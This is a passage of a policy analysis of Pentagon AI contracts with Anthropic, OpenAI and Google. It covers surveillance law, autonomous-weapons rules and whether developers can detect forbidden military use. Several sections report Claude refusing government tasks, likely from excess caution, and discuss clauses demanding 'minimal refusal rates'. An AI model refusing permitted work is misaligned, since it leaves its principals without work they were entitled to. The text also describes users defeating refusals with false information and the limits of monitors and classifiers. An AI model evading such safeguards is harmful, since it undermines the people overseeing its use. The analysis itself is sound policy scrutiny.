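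On August 31, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, where Gemini was already available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). More than 1.3 million people in the department had used the platform by May. In October, however, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

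### How the deals compare with Anthropic's demands

Anthropic's chief executive defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in selecting and engaging targets (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He did not object to partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine. The table compares his two exceptions with the other companies' terms.

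| Term | Anthropic's demands | OpenAI, February and March | Google, April (as reported) | xAI and the other May suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted scope | All lawful national security uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Any lawful purpose" for xAI; "lawful operational use" for the group |
| Named prohibitions | Mass domestic surveillance; fully autonomous weapons | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data; the weapons limit depends on other rules | None clearly binding; two uses for which the system "is not intended" | None public |
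| Control of the safety stack | No known demand; Claude Gov's monitor could not block requests | OpenAI, with "full discretion" | Google, but it must help adjust filters on request | Unknown |
| Place of deployment | Classified networks, mostly through contractors | Classified cloud only; no edge devices | Classified networks, through an API | Classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 |
| Supplier staff | Engineers to support the models; no role in operational decisions | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | Unknown | Unknown |
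| Remedy | Unknown | OpenAI says it could terminate over a violation | No veto over lawful operations; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Public text | Statements and some emails; no full draft | Eight quoted sentences and heavily redacted documents | A few phrases in the press | Announcements only |

The Pentagon's treatment of purchased data is the most puzzling part of the comparison. According to Amodei's internal memo, the Pentagon would have accepted Anthropic's terms if Anthropic had dropped the clause on bulk data. Yet within days, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's sentence on commercially acquired information.

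The two phrases may not cover the same thing. Anthropic's seems to have covered analyzing data in bulk, whoever the analyst was looking for, while OpenAI's prohibits deliberately tracking Americans. The Pentagon could have agreed not to track Americans deliberately and still kept bulk analysis, as in the case of the file from the foreign port. It may also have been more willing to make a concession to OpenAI, which had already agreed to the main clause and was facing a public backlash. Altman said he did not know the details of the offer made to Anthropic, but that Anthropic should have accepted if it had received the same one as OpenAI "in the end".

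### "More guardrails" or "safety theater"?

OpenAI claims that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It argues that, unlike labs that relied mainly on usage policies, it would run its own classifiers and could independently check whether the Pentagon was crossing OpenAI's red lines. Mulligan added that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

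The court record on Claude Gov later supported part of OpenAI's claim, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy there. If OpenAI runs the safety stack it described, it has more technical control than Anthropic had. But Anthropic's existing contract had no "all lawful use" clause, and its policy for military users forbade more uses than OpenAI's published terms do. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI's agreement has more safeguards, but not that it forbids more uses. OpenAI qualified its claim with "based on what we know", since it had presumably not seen Anthropic's contract.

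Amodei gave a much harsher assessment in the same memo, which he sent to more than 2,000 employees within hours of the February 27 announcements. He called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. He argued that a model has no information on whether a person will review its output, whether the data it is processing concerns Americans, or whether someone bought that data. He added that a user can often get around a refusal by giving the model false information about the data. He also pointed out that Hegseth could unilaterally change the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons.

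His argument about missing facts is sound, but it applies to any developer's safety stack, including Anthropic's. It also doesn't establish the 80 percent figure, which was a "general sense" rather than a measurement. Cleared staff might supply some of the facts that the model lacks, depending on what the Pentagon lets them see. The memo also predates the March 2 additions, so it doesn't address the sentence on purchased data.

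Amodei's account of his rivals' motives deserves more caution. He told employees that Palantir had offered both companies a classifier and had assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. But a person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Information that the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon deal, so the anecdote is weak evidence about the safeguards OpenAI planned to use. Amodei also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*).

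The Information published the memo on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone and wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He called the memo an out-of-date assessment but did not retract any particular criticism of OpenAI's safeguards.

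## What would "all lawful purposes" allow that a named prohibition would forbid?

An "all lawful purposes" clause restricts the government only as far as the law does. A named prohibition can also forbid legal uses that the developer refuses to support. American law allows many such uses. Agencies can buy records on millions of Americans, and the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons regulates them without banning them.

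The table compares three uses of a model under the terms Anthropic demanded and under those OpenAI and Google accepted. It gives the most likely reading of the contract wording alone. A developer's safety stack might still block a use that the wording allows.

| Use | Anthropic's demanded terms | OpenAI's original terms | OpenAI's amended terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining purchased location data on millions of Americans | Forbid it | Probably allow it | Unclear, though they forbid deliberately tracking an American | Discourage it, but allow it if lawful |
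| Running a drone that selects and engages targets unaided | Forbid it | Allow it if Pentagon policy does | The same | Discourage it without "appropriate" oversight, but allow it if lawful |
| Ranking targets for a person to approve | Allow it | Allow it | The same | Allow it |

### What surveillance law permits

Courts long held that the Fourth Amendment gives people little protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank. In 2018, the Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* and required a warrant for location records from a phone company.

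The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, read that ruling narrowly. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* quotes an internal memo in which the agency "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data for intelligence.

The government may be wrong that its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment. Laperruque (2026) points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the executive branch has never published its reasoning and that no independent court has ruled on the question. Until one does, an "all lawful purposes" clause in practice lets the Pentagon rely on its own untested opinion. Samir Jain, Laperruque's colleague at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2026) that current law allows the government to buy such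 data in bulk and have AI analyze it, even if the result is effectively mass surveillance.

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI disagreed. Asked whether the Pentagon might analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". Her answer is hard to reconcile with the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' phone locations, which The Hill reported in 2021. US Special Operations Command, which is not an intelligence agency, also bought location records from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, according to Laperruque. If 1 percent of those users were American, the command acquired location records for nearly a million Americans.

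FISA and Executive Order 12333 also leave gaps. Section 702 of FISA has let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It forbids intentionally targeting Americans, but the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners are collected too, and officials have been able to search the database for those Americans. Another part of FISA let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court accepted that this covered the phone records of nearly everyone in the country, on the theory that some of them might prove relevant. Congress later ended the program.

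Executive Order 12333 covers much of the spying that FISA does not, mostly abroad and without a court's approval. Laperruque lists several programs that gathered data on millions of people under the order. Agencies also rely on it when they buy data from brokers.

### Combining purchased location data

Suppose a military command buys a year of location records from five million American phones for foreign intelligence purposes, and government lawyers approve the purchase. The command asks a model to combine the records with browsing histories and find people who might be working for a foreign government.

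The terms Anthropic demanded would forbid the search even if it is legal, because it is mass surveillance of Americans. The clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis" that Anthropic reportedly refused to drop seems to describe it almost exactly. But the protection these terms offered would have depended on their final wording. According to the digital rights group EFF, the Pentagon reportedly agreed to respect Anthropic's red lines only "as appropriate", which would have let the Pentagon argue that a particular search was an exception.

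OpenAI's original terms probably allow the search. They bar only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and the command could argue that its monitoring is constrained because it has limited the search to a stated purpose, a single year and a few approved analysts. An OpenAI spokesperson read "unconstrained" more broadly in a statement carried by techyes, which ruled out analyzing Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". But the published sentence does not mention bulk analysis. It also ends with "as consistent with these authorities", meaning FISA, the executive order and the other listed rules, and the government believes those rules let it buy the data.

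The amended terms are stricter. They forbid using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans and mention purchased data. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who found Google's wording weak, thought their surveillance provisions seemed significantly better. The size of the improvement depends on several words that the published sentences do not define.

The restriction opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the law supports the restriction or that the restriction forbids only what is already illegal. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, leans toward the second reading, under which the Pentagon decides what the restriction means by interpreting the laws cited in it. A good argument against that reading is that the next sentence extends the restriction to commercially acquired information, which the government thinks it can lawfully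 buy. If the restriction covered only illegal surveillance, mentioning this information would add almost nothing, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect.

The sentence on purchased data would give the Pentagon a counterargument, because it records what "the Department understands" the restriction to prohibit instead of prohibiting it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thinks a government lawyer could argue that an understanding is weaker than a prohibition. The Intercept noted that Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point about the drafting does not depend on his motives.

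Another problem is the word "intentionally", which Tillipman warns "may swallow the prohibition" unless the definition of domestic surveillance covers foreseeable by-products. The government has long maintained that its collection of Americans' data under foreign intelligence programs is incidental. Her warning is most persuasive for data gathered abroad. In this example, the command chose a file consisting of Americans' records, so it could not plausibly call their presence an accident. It would have to argue that it was looking for foreign agents and did not intend to monitor anyone else.

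The command might also deny that the search is surveillance. Laperruque explains that the government has long applied the word to collecting data and not to searching what it already holds. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, whose anonymous writers consulted a national security lawyer, suggests nearly the opposite, that the government reserves "mass domestic surveillance" for searching its databases en masse. Under that definition, the command's search would count. Carson adds that "tracking" and "monitoring" might require watching someone over time, which could exclude a single search for people who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip.

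The phrase "use of commercially acquired" information weakens the claim that only collection counts. The amended terms probably forbid following a particular American through purchased records, but it is uncertain whether they forbid the search of five million phones. Unlike Anthropic's demand, they are not limited to *mass* surveillance, so an officer who used purchased data to follow one American would seem to breach OpenAI's amended contract but not Anthropic's two exceptions.

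OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies might not stop the search either, because the buyer is a military command. Laperruque asks whether an excluded agency could have another part of the Pentagon run a search for it, and how the exclusion would work in a joint task force. The exclusion may also be easy to lift. OpenAI says in its post that serving those agencies would take "a new agreement", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman described it as "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract.

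Google's reported terms would not stop the search. Bullock is probably right that "should not be used for" does not bind the Pentagon. Contract drafters generally write "shall not" to impose a duty, as in OpenAI's amended terms. Google could argue that a court should give its sentence some effect, but even if the sentence imposes no duty, it has the effect of helping Google disclaim responsibility for the use.

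### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to pass realistic tests and a legal review. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input.

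Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the officials who decide on development, as under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

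The directive does not define "appropriate". Astral Codex Ten quotes the US government's description of it as "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and kinds of warfare. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording when it revised the directive, and argued that the directive helps the United States continue developing these weapons. The Pentagon could answer that no single level of human involvement suits both a missile interceptor and a drone hunting for tanks. But that flexibility also lets the department that wants the weapon decide how much human judgment its use requires.

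The directive is also only a department policy. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has operated armed drones abroad, or agencies that police the border. The law of war applies to how the military uses any weapon, but it does not specifically forbid letting a machine choose the target.

### A drone that selects and engages targets unaided

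A commander sends a drone over a battlefield to destroy any tank of a certain model. The drone finds and attacks the tanks without anyone reviewing its choice of targets. Under the directive, this is an autonomous weapon, because a type of tank is too general to count as a target that a person has selected. If the commander had sent the drone after one particular formation of tanks, it would have been semi-autonomous and would not have needed the senior review.

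The terms Anthropic demanded would forbid the first version if it takes people, in Amodei's words, "out of the loop entirely" in selecting and engaging targets. It probably does, because nobody picks the individual tanks. The Pentagon might argue that the commander remained in the loop by choosing the area and the type of target. People don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so even a named prohibition would need a careful definition.

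OpenAI's terms on weapons, which the March amendment did not change, are much looser. They bar the Pentagon from having the model "independently direct" an autonomous weapon only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive requires human *judgment*, mainly in how the military designs and uses the weapon, rather than human control of each attack.

The clause does restrict some uses. If the Pentagon has approved a drone only as a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator must keep control over which targets it attacks, and handing that choice to OpenAI's model would break the contract. But once senior officials approve an autonomous version, the clause no longer forbids this. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI "in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which would make little sense if it banned such uses outright.

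OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need its models to run on the weapon, which its cloud-only contract does not allow. That restriction would rule out a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link, but not every autonomous weapon. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, much as a human pilot does. The delay and the need for a connection would make this less useful in battle, but the model could still attack targets that no person had approved.

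Google's terms cover the drone only in the same nonbinding words, and only if it lacks "appropriate human oversight and control". The Decoder reports that Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute at New York University, told The Information that appropriate oversight does not necessarily require a person to step in between identifying a target and ordering an attack. So even if the wording were binding, the Pentagon could argue that a commander had exercised enough oversight by approving the mission.

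### A model that ranks targets for approval

In another arrangement, a model analyzes satellite images and intercepted messages, ranks two hundred possible targets, and sends the list to an officer, who approves or rejects each target. All the developers' terms allow this if the operation is lawful. Anthropic's exception covers only fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI's terms do not prevent a person from approving the model's suggestions, and Google can cite the officer's review as the human oversight it asked for.

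The directive imposes few limits here. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets and prioritize selected ones, as long as an operator keeps control over which to attack. A ranking program on a headquarters computer might not count as part of a weapon. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change."

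Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the officer has little time to consider each target. An officer with one hour to review two hundred targets would have eighteen seconds for each. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose users reportedly spent less than a minute on each target it generated. One said he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". None of the developers' published or reported terms sets a minimum review time or requires the officer to see the underlying evidence.

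Claude was already doing similar work during the dispute. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Tillipman, it proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran through Palantir's Maven system. Anthropic had never objected to the military using Claude to help people choose targets.

Amodei's June 2026 interview with Bloomberg showed the limits of that position. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that any such use would not have violated the company's red lines. Amnesty International described the attack as an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children.

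Amodei's answer is correct under the terms Anthropic demanded, assuming a person approved the target. Those terms would require human involvement, but would not ensure that the person had good information or made a lawful decision. Under any of the contracts, the law of war, rather than Anthropic's red lines, would put an unlawful strike outside "all lawful purposes". A strike that kills children by mistake can still be lawful, in which case neither the clause nor the red lines would forbid using the model for it.

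### Does OpenAI's contract hold the government to today's law?

OpenAI claims that its contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". Mulligan said OpenAI intended "all lawful purposes" to mean purposes that were lawful when the parties signed. If so, the clause would be considerably stronger than it looks, because loosening the law later would not expand the uses it permits.

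The published wording mostly does not support OpenAI's reading that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. "Applicable law" ordinarily means the law that applies when someone acts, and companies that want a contract to use the law as of a fixed date usually say so. Astral Codex Ten calls OpenAI's reading "highly non-standard", and the lawyer its writers consulted also doubted it. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would be stronger evidence if the Pentagon confirmed that it had intended the same thing.

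The contract gives years for two of the surveillance statutes, the National Security Act of 1947 and FISA of 1978, but these years are part of the acts' names and do not specify which version of the law applies. If they did, the contract would refer to FISA as it stood before Congress added Section 702 in 2008, which neither party is likely to have meant.

The strongest evidence for OpenAI is the sentence that cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023. A change to the directive would test this. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. OpenAI had some warning that the directive might change. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous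 Weapons Rules* notes that Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" already implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

If the new version drops the senior review and requires less testing, OpenAI could argue that its models must still pass the tests required in 2023, because the dated sentence is about testing. It would have a much weaker case for keeping the senior review, which that sentence does not mention. The limit on directing autonomous weapons has no date, so it would probably follow the new directive. OpenAI's claim is therefore partly right about testing but probably wrong about human control.

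A supplier that kept invoking the 2023 directive might also worry about losing its contracts. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the same presidential order directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the order's policy.

Even a contract that clearly froze the text of the law would leave the government free to reinterpret it. Officials collected the phone records of nearly the whole country by reinterpreting the word "relevant" in a law whose text had not changed. Tillipman similarly points out that OpenAI's shared understanding with the Pentagon of what the Fourth Amendment and FISA require lasts only as long as the government keeps its current interpretation. A named prohibition also needs interpreting, but a ban on analyzing Americans' location data in bulk would at least apply whether or not government lawyers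 think the analysis is legal.

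## Can a developer detect or stop a forbidden use on a classified network?

A developer that runs its own model on a classified network can block some forbidden uses. It will miss many others, because the limits in the Pentagon deals depend on facts that a request often leaves out. If the government or a contractor runs the model, the developer may see nothing.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the D.C. Circuit, says that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude in a classified system, the company has no access to the model, cannot see how the military uses it and has no technical means to alter or disable it. Anthropic had reason to play down its control, because it was answering the charge that it might sabotage military operations. But according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government eventually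 abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

The facts that helped Anthropic against the sabotage charge also mean it could not check whether the Pentagon was respecting its red lines. OpenAI says its deployment will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross them. The company relies on trained refusals, classifiers, cloud-only deployment, cleared staff and the right to terminate.

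### Trained refusals

Developers train models to refuse certain kinds of requests. The training changes their weights, so the refusals work even on a network with no connection to the developer.

A refusal can stop a request that reveals a forbidden purpose. If an officer asks a model to choose people for a drone to kill without human review, the model has enough information to decline. An analyst's request to find the phones that appear in two lists probably doesn't give it enough information. Models also refuse inconsistently, so they will sometimes answer a request they should decline or decline one they should answer.

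The developer can remove a refusal by training a new version of the model. The Pentagon can't do this without access to the weights, but it can reject a version it dislikes. Anthropic says a deployed model is "static", that the company cannot push changes the Pentagon hasn't approved, and that the government can test any aspect of a model's behavior before using it.

The D.C. Circuit thought this gave the Pentagon too little protection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Testing reduces the risk of surprises, but no test can include every request that might come up in a war.

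### The Claude refusals

In February, before the dispute reached court, a senior administration official argued that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to have Claude unexpectedly block certain applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit cited instances of Claude supposedly refusing government requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects that Anthropic later resolved these problems. The firm's summary does not identify the tasks or explain the fix, so readers cannot tell from it whether Claude was enforcing one of Anthropic's limits or was too cautious.

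Excessive caution is the more likely explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that standard versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, and it trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the company's usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. That could be true even if Claude refused some tasks, provided the refusals had other causes. In early March, thezvi wrote that nobody had claimed Claude Gov had refused a request it should have accepted, but given the court's later account, that is no longer true.

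Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. If Anthropic fixed the refusals by retraining Claude, it used the same power that troubled the court, because a developer that can train a model to stop refusing a task can also train it to refuse one.

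### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A customer can also try to limit refusals by contract. The Pentagon did so in the disputed document P00003, which called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for "national security problem sets". OpenAI says it rejected the wording. The Justice Department's lawyer initially confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation.

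Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Emil Michael at the Pentagon, told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. He promised a full account of the error and said he would look into releasing the correct version, but stopped responding. The Justice Department's lawyer also promised the correct document but gave no "definitive timeline". The document had not appeared by September 8, so OpenAI's account remains plausible but unconfirmed.

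The disputed phrase could describe very different models. A refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that a model declines, and the document did not describe the requests in its "problem sets". A low rate on routine summaries of secret reports would mean only that the model did ordinary intelligence work, while a low rate on requests to choose targets would mean that it rarely declined to help with strikes.

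Under either reading, the clause would have given OpenAI conflicting duties. A supplier that must minimize refusals cannot easily use them to hold its customer to a contract. OpenAI said in February that it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off" and would not remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance. That leaves it room to loosen many less important safeguards.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is uneasy about leaving that choice to OpenAI. She told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations", including the guardrails on a military's use of AI.

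### Classifiers and monitoring

A classifier, which is separate from the model it protects, scores a request or an answer and can block it, let it through or flag it for a person to review. Developers can usually update a classifier faster than retrain a large model. Monitoring can also reveal patterns that no single request would show, such as an account that searches location records thousands of times a day.

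Classifiers, like refusals, have to rely on the request without facts about the wider operation. A search for American phones in a war zone might be illegal surveillance or an attempt to find a missing pilot. Blocking every such search would stop legitimate work, so a developer might prefer to flag these searches for review.

False alarms create a lot of work for the reviewers. Suppose a command sends 100,000 requests a day and ten of them break the contract. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the permitted requests would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. The reviewers would have to examine more than 100 flags for each violation they found, and for many of those flags they would have to ask the command what it was doing.

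Monitoring also achieves little if the developer cannot read the results. thezvi wrote in March, partly from private sources, that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. But Judge Rita Lin found in August, with better documentation, that the monitor could not block anything and that Anthropic could not see its scores.

OpenAI says it will run and update its own classifiers. If the contract is as the company describes it, only OpenAI could switch them off. But the records of what they flag would be classified, so most of OpenAI's employees could not read them. The Pentagon would probably also have to approve updates before they entered its network. Google has less control, since it reportedly must help adjust its filters when the government asks.

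### What a supplier can know

Google employees who opposed their company's classified work argued that a supplier cannot know what happens on a classified network. Anthropic's experience supports their argument. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had to ask Palantir what part Claude had played in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. A senior Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies that it expressed concern, but the episode shows that a supplier can damage its relationship with a customer by asking how its product was used.

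The employees doubted that Google would find out if its AI was used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. When asked about its April deal, Google publicly restated its opposition to both uses but didn't answer this objection.

A company that keeps its own logs and has staff with security clearances to read them could notice some violations, so the employees' argument is too strong if it means that a supplier can never know anything. The company would still know much less about the government's use than about its commercial customers' use, and the government would decide how much the company's staff could see.

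### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI is "confident" that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons, partly because the models will run only in the cloud. That argument works for a weapon that needs the model throughout its flight, because a jammed or slow connection could make the weapon fail.

But the model could choose the targets while other software flies the weapon. Suppose drones send pictures of a battlefield to a classified data center, where OpenAI's model picks out fifty tanks, ranks them and assigns one to each drone. No officer reviews the list. A small program on each drone then steers it to the coordinates and attacks. OpenAI's model runs only in the cloud, but the whole system is an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets without further human action.

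Jamming might not stop this attack, because the drones need the model only until they have their targets. A delay of several seconds would matter little against parked tanks. Moving tanks would be harder to hit, but the onboard program could follow a tank that the model had already selected.

Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. thezvi reports that the company thought the restriction made no difference because its models would run in the cloud for such uses anyway. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* mentions a "rejected cloud workaround" in Anthropic's own talks with the Pentagon. Anthropic was also willing to support missile defense while the military, as Albergotti reports, was using Claude through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's platform.

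That arrangement also shows that cloud deployment alone doesn't help a developer detect misuse. Claude ran in the cloud, but Anthropic could not see what the military did with it. If OpenAI has an advantage, it is because OpenAI itself runs the safety stack in the cloud.

Even then, the stack might not distinguish the fifty-tank attack from a permitted use, because the model could produce the same list of coordinates whether an officer reviews it or the drones follow it directly. OpenAI would need to inspect the software that receives the list to tell the difference, and none of the contract language it has published gives it that right.

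Shutting the model down would not recall drones that already had their targets, so someone would need a separate way to stop them. During the talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon proposed to "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", but only "as appropriate". thezvi points out that the Pentagon could have decided an override was inappropriate, for example because an enemy might take control of it.

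### Cleared staff

OpenAI plans to have engineers with security clearances help the government use its models, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These employees could provide some of the information the technical safeguards lack. For example, an engineer who helped connect the model to the drones would know whether the software waited for an officer's approval.

However, employees can notice only what they are allowed to see. A clearance makes someone eligible for classified information but does not entitle them to all of it, and access to the most sensitive programs requires individual approval. An engineer might improve a tool for sorting satellite images without learning that another unit had connected it to a weapon.

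The government can also end this safeguard by withdrawing an employee's clearance or access. Anthropic told the court that any access its cleared engineers received would come solely from the Pentagon, which would also oversee their work. This was a good answer to the sabotage charge, but it also means the engineers could not act as independent inspectors.

OpenAI has not explained what "in the loop" means. Its staff might approve certain uses, review them afterwards or only give technical advice. Approval seems unlikely, since the Pentagon objected strongly to what it saw as Anthropic's demand for an approval role.

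It is also unclear what an employee should do about a use that the Pentagon considers lawful and OpenAI does not. Sam Altman has said that it is not OpenAI's place to interpret the law, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional uses whatever the Pentagon thought. thezvi could not reconcile the two statements. An engineer who believed a search was unconstitutional would need to know which statement to follow, and might not be able to discuss the search in detail with a manager who lacked the right clearance.

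### The right to terminate

OpenAI's right to terminate the contract over a violation does not help it discover one. That right might discourage violations if officials thought OpenAI would find out and would be willing to give up the contract.

OpenAI would first have to show that the Pentagon had breached the contract. The evidence might be secret, and the Pentagon could argue that a disputed search was not "intentional" surveillance. The contract may also require OpenAI to give notice, or to give the Pentagon time to correct the problem, before it can leave.

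OpenAI could stop a forbidden use by ending its contract if it controlled the service and could switch it off. Anthropic could have ended its agreement and still been unable to shut down copies of Claude already running in the Pentagon's systems. Switching off a model would also end its permitted uses, including any that troops were depending on. That makes ending the contract a poor response to a single unlawful search, and a supplier might reasonably prefer to complain in private.

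The government may also prevent a supplier from leaving promptly. Hegseth, for example, ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

Suppliers sometimes cut off a military customer. Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 after journalists reported how the unit was using them. OpenAI might also have to rely on a leak to learn of a violation that its own safeguards missed.

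## May the US government exclude or punish a developer over its terms?

The US government may stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes. In its dispute with Anthropic, it also excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain and ordered military contractors to cut all ties with it. A federal district court in California and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on these measures in August and September 2026. Under these rulings, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts but cannot bar its contractors from using Claude for unrelated business.

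### Declining to buy, excluding and ordering a boycott

The law gives agencies wide freedom to drop a supplier by letting its contract run out, terminating the contract or choosing a competitor. But the government may not end a contract just to punish the contractor for speaking on a public issue. When Judge Rita Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it could end one solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

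Excluding a supplier also prevents it from competing for later work, and can stop other companies from using it as a subcontractor. Agencies normally exclude suppliers through suspension or debarment, which have rules on notifying the company and hearing its response. Supply chain statutes provide a separate procedure for suppliers that endanger government systems.

A boycott order reaches business unrelated to the government. Read literally, Hegseth's February 27 ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic barred an airline that carries troops under a Pentagon contract from using Claude to answer passengers' questions. According to Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean*, no available information showed that the Pentagon had put his decision into effect.

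In court, the government conceded that no statute authorized the boycott and asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. She refused because he had called the decision final and effective immediately, and because the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

### How the two statutes define a supply chain risk

Congress enacted 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the legal site Lawfare. In 2018 it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which gave every executive agency similar powers under 41 U.S.C. 4713. Hegseth invoked both statutes against Anthropic on March 3, 2026.

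| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the exclusion protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces | Information technology more broadly |
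| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful (September 25), but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Under either statute, the agency must find that it has no less intrusive way to reduce the risk. Section 3252 also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which alternatives it considered. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to respond before the agency decides, but an agency with an urgent national security reason can act first, as the Pentagon did.

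Lawfare explains that a challenge under section 4713 goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

### Judge Lin's rulings on section 3252

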